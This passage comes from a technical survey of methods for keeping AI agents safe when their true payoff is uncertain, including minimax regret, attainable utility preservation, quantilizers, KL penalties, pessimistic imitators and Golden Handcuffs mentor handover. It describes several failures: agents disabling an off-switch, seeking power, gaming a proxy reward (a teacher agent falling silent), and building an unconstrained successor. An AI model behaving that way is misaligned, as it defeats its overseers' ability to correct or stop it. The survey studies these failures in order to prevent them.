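The set may contain infinitely many payoffs, so Regan and Boutilier keep a short list of payoffs, each paired with a rival policy, and alternate between two steps. They first solve a quick linear programme to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the list. Then they search the whole set for the payoff and rival that give this policy its largest regret, and add that pair to the list. The first step gives a lower limit on the lowest achievable maximum regret and the second gives an upper limit, and the procedure stops when the two are equal. On the energy-grid table, a planner who began with payoff 1 would pick the rewrite, find that it has a regret of 20 under payoff 3, switch to small changes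 and stop, without needing payoff 2.

Searching for the worst payoff takes the most computation. The problem is nonlinear because the objective multiplies two unknowns, the payoff and the rival policy. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer programme, which can take exponentially longer to solve as it grows. A designer who stops early still has a valid bound, because each completed search gives the exact maximum regret of the current policy. They also use regret to choose questions for a person, such as whether an action is worth at least a given amount, so that a few answers can shrink the set of possible payoffs where it matters most.

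### When training hides the wrong goal

Minimax regret can also help when the designer knows the payoff but can't tell which goal the agent has learned. A mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner, and its mistake shows only when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training against it.

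Each maze is a level. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best true return there. In the other levels, any policy that is best for the proxy falls at most $C$ short. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ of those in use. Ordinary training aims to maximise the average return and finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

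The first theorem shows that when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy within the margin pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, $\beta$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.8, a policy could lose at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 afterwards. Ordinary training could produce such a policy, though the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

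The second theorem replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary who chooses the mix $\Lambda$ to maximise expected regret $G$. If a policy's worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

$$G(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{use}})\ \le\ \max_{\Lambda}G(\pi,\Lambda)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi',\Lambda)+\varepsilon\ =\ \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the adversary could have chosen the mix of levels the agent meets in use. The final equality holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in every level and have no regret. The shortfall in use is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, however the mix changes. If the agent can't see the whole level, the bound increases by the regret that no policy could avoid.

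Maximin training gives no such protection. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every policy scores zero there, and an adversary who minimises return will choose them. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary who maximises regret has no reason to choose them. The agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on the maximin objective didn't become capable in any levels.

The experiments used three grid worlds, two where a mouse seeks cheese and one where it collects keys to open chests. The standard method drew levels from a fixed mix. Two regret-based methods instead stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. The more flexible of the two, ACCEL, also edited stored levels to make similar ones. Under the standard method, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in two environments and about 1% in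 the third. When a solver supplied the exact best return for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to one in 100,000.

In other cases, training fell short of the theorem's guarantee. The adversary could use only levels it had already encountered, so when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods also failed unless they could create some by editing. Regret is also measured against the best achievable return, which designers usually have to estimate. When ACCEL used the highest score so far as its estimate, it did worse than the standard method on keys and chests, because agents rarely reach high scores by chance in levels with few chests.

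The theorem also assumes that the true payoff is reliable in the rare levels, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a written payoff may be wrong there. Their guarantee hedges only over environments, so a designer who is unsure of the payoff would have to add candidate payoffs to the adversary's choices.

### Repeated decisions

An agent that decides again and again can learn from its losses. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, gave an algorithm for this called Hedge. The agent has $N$ candidates, which might be 1,000 control policies, each the best for a different payoff. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. In each round the agent picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then learns the loss $\ell_{t,i}$, between 0 and 1, of every candidate $i$ and updates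 the weights:

$$w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

The proof follows the total weight $W_t$. If $\bar\ell_t$ is the agent's expected loss in round $t$, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$W_{t+1}\le W_t\,e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

So the total shrinks quickly whenever the agent does badly. But it can't fall below the weight of the best candidate, which is $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$ after $T$ rounds. Combining the two facts and taking logarithms gives

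$$L_{\text{agent}}-L_{\text{best}}\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, whose constant factor comes from a later refinement of the original analysis. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186, or 0.019 a round. A million candidates would only raise it to about 263. The bound assumes no task distribution and holds even if an adversary chooses the losses.

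To achieve this bound, Hedge requires the loss of every candidate after each round, including the 999 that the agent did not follow. If the agent saw only the loss of the one it followed, the best possible bound would be of order $\sqrt{TN}$, or about 3,200 in this example. Hedge's bound also limits regret rather than loss, so an agent choosing among 1,000 bad policies will still perform badly. If the best candidate loses 0.4 a round, the agent may lose up to 0.419.

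### Learning when nobody reveals the payoff

Designers struggle to supply losses in true payoff. An engineer often finds it easier to demonstrate a good fix than to score every possible one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that answers a question, then sees one correct answer, and never finds out whether its own was also correct. They assume that the true payoff belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal R$.

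Copying the demonstrator is risky in this setting. Suppose the true payoff accepts only answer 0, and another candidate payoff accepts both 0 and 1. Every demonstration is 0, so the data never rule out the second payoff, and a learner that picks any policy consistent with the data may answer 1 to new questions. A hedging learner answers 0 because both payoffs accept it.

The rule of Joshi and colleagues gives every candidate payoff a weight of 1 and chooses the answer that candidates with the most total weight accept. After the demonstration, it updates the weights as follows:

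| Candidate's verdict | New weight |
|---|---|
| Rejects the demonstration | 0 |
| Accepts both answers | Unchanged |
| Accepts the demonstration, rejects the learner's answer | Doubled |

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the weight gained by doubling is no more than the weight that the rule removes from candidates who accepted only the learner's answer. The true payoff always accepts the demonstration, and its weight doubles each time the learner is wrong. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the initial total $|\mathcal R|$, so

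$$M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|.$$

If one of 1,000 candidates is always right, a learner that takes a majority vote among the surviving candidates makes at most nine mistakes, however long it runs. A simpler rule that follows any one surviving candidate is only guaranteed to make at most 999.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. In that case Joshi and colleagues adjust the weights more gently, with a step size $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and prove that

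$$\text{learner's shortfall}\ \le\ (1+2\gamma)\times\text{demonstrator's shortfall}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\gamma},$$

where both shortfalls are totals against the best possible answers. A careless demonstrator therefore weakens the guarantee in proportion to the payoff lost.

The bound is weak for large models, despite the logarithm. If a neural network with $n$ parameters of 32 bits each represents the payoff, $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ can be as large as $32n$. For a payoff model with 70 million parameters, the theorem would allow about 2.2 billion mistakes. Keeping a separate weight for each possible network would also be infeasible.

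The rule is also restricted to a finite set of payoffs, but payoffs often depend on continuous quantities, such as how much weight cost gets relative to outages. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) extends the rule to continuous classes. Simply covering the class with a grid of candidates, so that every payoff has one within distance $\epsilon$, leaves an error of up to $2\epsilon$ a round. These errors add up, and with $d$ parameters even the best grid gives a total loss that grows like $d\log T$.

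Dewasurendra uses grids at every level of accuracy and combines them in a single vote. Each candidate accepts an answer if, by its own reckoning, the answer is close enough to the best. When the learner's loss exceeds $2^{-j}$, the candidate nearest to the truth on grid $j$ rejects the answer and its weight doubles. If $N_j$ is the number of candidates on that grid, the number of such rounds is at most $\log_2N_j+j$. Large losses are therefore rare, and adding up over all sizes gives a total that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If a grid of accuracy $\epsilon$ needs at most $(A/\epsilon)^d$ candidates, then

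$$\text{total loss}\ \le\ d\,(\log_2A+3)+2.$$

With $d=10$ and $A=3$, this is just under 48.

In a test on film ratings from ten users, the learner had a mean total loss of 3.5 over 256 rounds, compared with 14.8 for the choices it learned from. A fitted model defined the true payoff, so the test checks the algorithm but provides little evidence of what the users wanted. The main obstacle is computation, because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with $d$. Dewasurendra gives a fast exact method only for payoffs that vary along a single dimension.

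### A penalty as a hedge

The penalties in the previous section, which keep a policy near a reference, also hedge across payoffs. Ortega explains the connection in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (May 2026) for an agent that observes a situation $s$ and chooses an action $a$. Besides its loss $\ell(s,a)$, the agent incurs a penalty $D/\beta$ for departing from its average behaviour $P(a)$, where $D$ is a divergence such as KL and a larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty.

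A convex penalty equals the maximum of a family of linear functions, a fact that mathematicians call Fenchel duality. Applied here, it gives

$$\frac1\beta D\big(P(\cdot|s)\,\|\,P\big)=\max_{C}\Big\{\sum_aP(a|s)\,C(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_aP(a)f^*\big(\beta C(a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f^*$ depends on the choice of divergence. The right-hand side describes an adversary who adds $C(a)$ to the loss of each action and pays a price for doing so. Minimising loss plus penalty is therefore the same as minimising loss against this adversary.

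Suppose there are two equally common situations, and in each the right action has a loss of 0 and the wrong one a loss of 1. With the KL divergence and $\beta=2$, the agent chooses correctly 88% of the time. The adversary's best reply adds 0.283 to the loss of the right action and subtracts 0.717 from that of the wrong one, so both have a loss of 0.283. The agent's ordinary expected loss is 0.119, and the difference of 0.164 is the penalty. Ortega treats 0.283 as a certificate against any change to the losses that costs the adversary no more than this one. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 protects against larger changes, but the agent then chooses wrongly 27% of the time, even if the original losses were correct.

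A developer who chooses a penalty also chooses which errors in the payoff to protect against. KL and chi-squared penalties cover different errors. If the true payoff differs from the proxy in a way the penalty does not cover, the certificate does not apply, and Ortega warns that the loss could be "arbitrarily bad".

### Harm that cannot be undone

An agent can have low regret over many rounds and still lose heavily if one mistake is permanent. Hedge's regret bound compares the agent with other candidates along the path the agent took. Suppose that in round 100 the agent destroys a generator, after which every candidate loses 1 in every round. No candidate then does better than the agent, so its regret stops growing. The regret bound of 186 still holds, even though the agent loses at least 9,900 over the 10,000 rounds.

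The mistake bounds have a similar weakness. Nine mistakes may be acceptable from a system that recommends films, but one could damage a power grid. Better algorithms can't remove this problem entirely. Dewasurendra constructs $d$ situations, each with one action worth 1 and another worth 0, where earlier demonstrations reveal nothing about the next situation. In the worst case, a learner that must act before it sees a demonstration makes at least $d/2$ full-sized mistakes on average.

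Minimax regret does better in one respect, in that a planner can count permanent damage in the value of a policy before the agent acts. But it weighs that damage against missed gains. Suppose an irreversible change to the grid gains 100 under one payoff and loses 60 under another, while refusing gives 0 under both. A maximin agent refuses. An agent that minimises its largest expected regret makes the change with probability 0.625, because its expected regret is then 37.5 under either payoff. If the agent can also ask somebody first, and asking reduces the value of the outcome by 5, then asking has a regret of 5 under both payoffs and the agent asks. It is cautious here only because the designer included an option that delays the irreversible step.

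### Keeping other goals within reach

Some researchers try to make an agent prefer such options in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers can correct a bad payoff after seeing the agent's mistakes, but the correction is useless if the agent has already broken what the correct payoff requires. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), hedges over auxiliary payoffs $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which can be random. The agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the best return it could still get under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then maximises

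$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_iQ_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the payoff the designer wrote, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a machine reduces the agent's ability to pursue many goals, so it incurs a large penalty, even if none of the auxiliary payoffs is the correct one.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent could avoid being shut down without penalty, because staying on improves its ability to achieve most goals. The agent also compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If it instead compared the action with a world where it had never acted, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to cancel the penalty.

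Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. As few as five random auxiliary payoffs were enough to make the agent cautious, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve many others. When the penalty strength $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and with it every auxiliary payoff.

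The version that learned without a model of its world failed a test with an off-switch. With an auxiliary payoff of 1 for every step the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty reflects a difference of only 1, although shutdown would remove nearly all of the 250. One remedy is to use a model to compare what happens several steps later.

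Turner and colleagues prove that the learning process converges, but they give no general limit on how much true payoff the resulting agent could lose. The protection depends on a correlation between goals that does not always hold. For example, if the auxiliary payoffs depend only on what the agent's sensors record, the agent incurs no penalty for damage the sensors miss. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. He also says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

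## Staying close to behaviour known to be safe

Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing. Other researchers compare the agent's behaviour with that of people or systems that have a good record. They argue that if the agent stays close enough to this trusted behaviour, nobody needs to know the true payoff. If engineers have run the energy grid for years without disaster, their ordinary actions lose little true payoff, whatever that payoff is. An agent that takes the same actions, only somewhat more or less often, should therefore have limited exposure. The strength of the limit depends on how designers measure the agent's departure from the trusted behaviour, and on whether they have that behaviour itself or a learned copy.

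### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). She was concerned about agents that maximise an incomplete payoff. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

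A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $b(a)$, the probability that trusted behaviour would produce action $a$. It ranks actions by proxy payoff, keeps the top-ranked actions whose total probability under $b$ is $q$, and samples from them in proportion to $b(a)$. With $q=0.01$, the agent samples from the 1% of trusted behaviour with the highest proxy payoff.

Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the hidden cost of an action, meaning true payoff lost in ways the proxy leaves out. The quantilizer's probability $p(a)$ is at most $b(a)/q$ for every action, so

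$$\mathbb E_p[c]=\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a b(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E_b[c]}{q}.$$

If the engineers' actions cause an average hidden harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes an expected harm of at most 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. But the bound requires that no action has negative harm. Otherwise, large hidden benefits could cancel large hidden harms in the engineers' average, and the quantilizer might select mostly the harmful actions.

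No rule that meets this guarantee for every possible non-negative cost has a higher expected proxy payoff than the quantilizer. The entire cost could fall on a single action, so the guarantee requires $p(a)\le b(a)/q$ for each action. The quantilizer gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one, which maximises expected proxy payoff under those caps. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more so than the general advice to stay near a safe policy.

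The same commenter describes a simpler method that is almost as good, sampling $N$ actions and taking the best. Its expected cost is at most $N$ times the base cost, because the chosen action's cost can't exceed the total cost of all $N$ actions. Whether either method is worth using depends on the task. According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing beats plain imitation if some fairly common actions do much better than average. If the good actions are extremely rare, the agent can reach them only with a $q$ so small that the bound becomes useless.

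Repeated choices weaken the bound quickly. Suppose one change to the grid disables a backup and the next overloads the line it protected, so the harm depends on both. Each choice can make its action 100 times as likely, so the pair can become 10,000 times as likely. If the base expected harm of a pair is 0.001, the bound is 10, which is useless when harm can't exceed 1. To keep the overall factor at 100 over ten choices, the agent would have to sample from the top 63% each time, which is barely selective. It could instead quantilize once over complete plans, but someone would have to estimate how likely the engineers were to follow each one.

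### Penalties on KL divergence

The KL penalty that chatbot developers use discourages departures instead of capping them. The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a base policy $\pi_0$ is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat:

$$D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

The agent maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\beta D(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where $U$ is the proxy payoff and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best policy for this objective is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the payoff:

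$$\pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}.$$

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, this policy can make a response at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as before. Bounded payoffs therefore lead to a cap much like the quantilizer's.

A limit on KL divergence alone is looser than a cap on the probability ratio because it restricts only the average log ratio. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a disaster from 0.001 to at most 0.1. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to about 0.75.

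Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that unbounded payoffs make this much worse. They write the proxy as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true payoff and $X$ is an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the proxy is heavy-tailed, policies can have an arbitrarily high average proxy payoff with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

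The proof works by moving a little probability to extreme payoffs. Suppose the new policy's payoff exceeds $t$ with probability $10/t$, which raises the average payoff by at least about 10. The table shows the divergence this requires when the base policy's payoff has a heavy tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and when it has a light tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
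|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent can make the same gain with almost no divergence from the base policy by aiming for more extreme scores. If those scores are errors and the true payoff $V$ is light-tailed, the agent gets a huge proxy payoff but about as much true payoff as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

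In that case the optimisation is wasted, but the agent does no worse than before. If the true losses are heavy-tailed, however, the same calculation applies to them, so a policy with almost no divergence can have an enormous expected loss. A quantilizer avoids this, because with $q=0.01$ it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event only to one in ten million. The KL-limited policy in the first row of the table raises the probability of such an event to 1%.

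A further theorem shows that weakening the KL penalty raises the true payoff without limit if the true payoff has no upper limit, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true payoff follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true payoff is between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true payoff, yet selecting for extreme proxy scores returns the true payoff to its ordinary average of 0, because large errors produce such scores more easily than high true payoffs do.

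Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's results on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in payoff. This suggests that heavy tails are not yet a practical problem for models like these, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Kwa and colleagues expect that later sources of payoff could have heavier tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. Financial returns are one example, and a designer can't cut off extreme payoffs in that setting because the agent would then ignore very large losses.

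### When the trusted policy is a learned copy

The base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model and still do things those people would avoid. Suppose engineers never delete a certain backup, but a model trained on their work gives the deletion a probability of 0.0001 because its training data don't rule the deletion out. An agent that copies the model has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite.

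The main theorem shows how an optimiser could exploit this. It concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal imitator that weighs every computable model of the demonstrator by Bayes' rule and halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. Any program that predicts the engineers well can be altered by adding an instruction to maximise the proxy payoff once some event $E$ has happened. Until $E$ happens, the altered program makes the same predictions as the original, so the data cannot distinguish the two. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the altered programs keep at least a share of about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight.

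An agent can therefore wait for $E$ and then follow the instruction, with a total divergence of at most about $\Delta$ bits. The instruction is short if $E$ and the proxy payoff are simple. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

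The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone, as scored by another model. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student stayed silent too. Starting this pattern used most of the budget, and continuing it used little. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably.

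In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who behaves this way. Their experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can amplify simple behaviour the imitator has not ruled out. It doesn't test whether the best policies for real payoffs are simple, and it used Mixtral, which is not an explicit Bayesian imitator.

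Changing the measure of distance doesn't always help. Under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues instead change the imitator. Their *pessimistic imitator* considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, it gets 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remainder. If the true demonstrator $\mu$ is among the models considered, the imitator $\nu$ never gives an action more probability than $\mu$ does, so

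$$D(\pi\|\nu)\ \ge\ D(\pi\|\mu).$$

An agent within a given distance of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the real demonstrator. Requests for help become rare over time. For imitation without a separate payoff, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) bounds the total divergence from the demonstrator by a quantity that grows like $t^{2/3}$, so the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero. The ideal imitator is intractable, but an ensemble of networks might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the data.

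Later work addresses both problems. The max-min bound of Liu and colleagues (2026) uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a policy makes rare events common. The bound requires the true payoff to have a finite variance but not a light tail. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the penalty and instead builds on an earlier design that makes the agent pessimistic and gives it a mentor.

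### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from the fact that nobody can list every disaster beforehand. Its agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. This is maximin with an uncertainty set that changes as the agent learns. Because pessimism makes the agent avoid exploring, it sometimes lets a trusted mentor choose, especially when the mentor might do much better.

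The safety theorem concerns any event that a program can recognise, within set limits on time and memory, from the agent's history. For each such event $E$, the agent considers a "doom" model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two models fit the data equally well. If the doom model is in the set, any action that triggers $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor. Writing $w_E$ for the doom model's starting weight, Cohen and Hutter prove that

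$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The designer doesn't need to know what $E$ is. But if the doom model starts with a weight of one in a million, 99% confidence requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. A long period of mentor-led actions beforehand can help by raising the weights of the true world and its doom version together.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The agent can even outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2, the agent learns to choose the first more than half the time. The proof doesn't give a rate of learning, so an operator can't tell how long the agent will need its mentor.

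### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the design and add a rate. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and, by its own estimate, a lot to lose. The name "golden handcuffs" comes from pay packages that make employees reluctant to leave.

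At each step the agent computes the best expected value it can get, as a discounted average of future rewards, and compares it with a fixed threshold of −1. If the value is above the threshold, the agent normally takes the action that maximises it. At or below the threshold, a mentor chooses the next action. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most

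$$(1-p)\cdot1+p\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)p.$$

This is at or below −1 when $p\ge 2/(L+1)$. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the agent to hand control to the mentor. The mentor may be a person or a trusted program, and needs to know one safe action but need not recognise every dangerous one.

The agent also needs to learn what the mentors can do. At step $t$ it starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the length of these periods grows like $\ln t$. At step one million, the probability is 1%, and with a discount factor of 0.9 each period lasts about 23 steps.

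**The regret theorem.** Let $V^{\tau}_t$ be the true value of following mentor $\tau$ from the agent's position at step $t$, and $V^{\text{GH}}_t$ the value of continuing with the Golden Handcuffs agent. For mentors with at least a fixed probability of selection, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_\tau V^{\tau}_t-V^{\text{GH}}_t\Big)_+^2\right]=O\big(T^{2/3}\ln T\big).$$

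The total squared shortfall grows more slowly than $T$, so its average goes to zero. When the discount factor is 0.9, random mentor periods take up at most about 5% of the first billion steps. The expected number of safety handovers is finite, no matter how long the agent runs.

However, the constants are very large. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed $T$, and the full bound is informative only when it is below $T$. With one mentor, a discount factor of 0.9 and a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this takes about $4\times10^{16}$ steps when $L=9$, and about $2\times10^{28}$ when $L=999$. The agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't show it.

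This bound compares the agent with the alternatives only from the position the agent has already reached, as Hedge's bound does in the example of the destroyed generator. Irreversible harm therefore needs a separate theorem.

The safety theorem relies on a measure of novelty. A moment is novel if a short program that reads the agent's history as it arrives can halt at exactly that moment, because the moment is then easy to distinguish from everything before it. The first occurrence of a simple event is always novel.

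Combining any such halting program with a model of the world that fits the data gives a model that predicts ordinary rewards until the program halts and $-L$ forever afterwards. The program has not halted before, so the combined model fits the past as well as the original does. If the novel moment has a short description, the combined models have enough weight to push the expected value below −1, and the mentor takes over. The agent also computes what would follow each action, so the optimising policy doesn't take an action that would create such a moment.

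To state the result, let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can decide, for any history, whether event $E$ has just happened. For some constant $C$, if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C},$$

then the optimising policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. If the mentors never cause $E$, the agent never causes it. The protection continues for a while even after a mentor triggers the event. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required value, the optimising policy can't bring $E$ about until it has already happened at least 36 times.

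Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this bound doesn't weaken as the true world becomes more complex. It also holds with certainty if the mentors are safe and the agent computes its expected values exactly.

### What a working version would need

The agent isn't computable. Its prior includes every environment that a program can approximate from below, and no program can always decide whether its expected value has fallen to the threshold. Cohen and Hutter's limits on time and memory would make a version computable, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be very slow. They suggest that neural networks may approximate the ideal prior well enough, because networks also seem to favour simple explanations.

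A practical version would therefore need a network that assigns disaster a small but sufficient probability in new situations and a lower one in familiar situations. Developers would have to build in this pessimism deliberately, because standard training favours accurate prediction of past data, which contain no reward of $-L$. They would also need experiments to find a value of $L$ that gives useful protection without constant handovers.

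The mentors have to act safely from any situation the agent leaves them in. An engineer who runs the grid well under normal conditions might make a mistake when taking over after thousands of automated changes. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open.

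### The cost in new strategies

The main objection to all these methods is that they make an agent safe by having it give up strategies nobody has tried. A quantilizer can only choose actions that its base distribution already produces. The Golden Handcuffs agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so if a simple program could recognise a breakthrough that no mentor can achieve, the safety theorem also rules out the optimising policy achieving it.

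The regret results answer part of this by showing that caution need not leave the agent worse than its best mentor in the long run. The coin example shows that an agent can even beat a mentor by choosing familiar actions more consistently. A grid operator who wants engineering as good as the best engineer's, while calling on that engineer less and less often, would lose little through the agent's caution. But the theorems compare the agent only with its mentors, so they guarantee nothing for a user who wants a discovery beyond the mentors' ability. Cohen and colleagues similarly expect their own method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but no more.

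Lowering $L$ gives the agent more freedom, but the theorem then covers fewer disasters. The threshold depends on how complex an event is, not on whether it is good or bad. A catastrophe that needs a long description, such as a subtle dependence between thousands of control settings, may therefore fall outside the guarantee for the same reason that an intricate improvement remains possible. Covering each extra bit of complexity doubles the required $L$, and for large $L$, each doubling multiplies the time before the regret bound becomes informative by about 64.

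## Certifying a finished agent from sampled tasks

The Golden Handcuffs theorems describe an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. Statistical testing gives a more practical kind of bound for agents that already exist. Evaluators test the trained agent on a sample of cases and calculate how often, or how badly, it could fail on further cases from the same source. The calculation uses only the test results, so it works whatever the agent's training method or internal design. The bound applies only to the version they tested, so developers who retrain the agent have to test it again.

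### Counting failures

Suppose engineers give the grid agent 300 independent tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. An agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such samples.

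If the agent fails $k$ times in $n$ tasks, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

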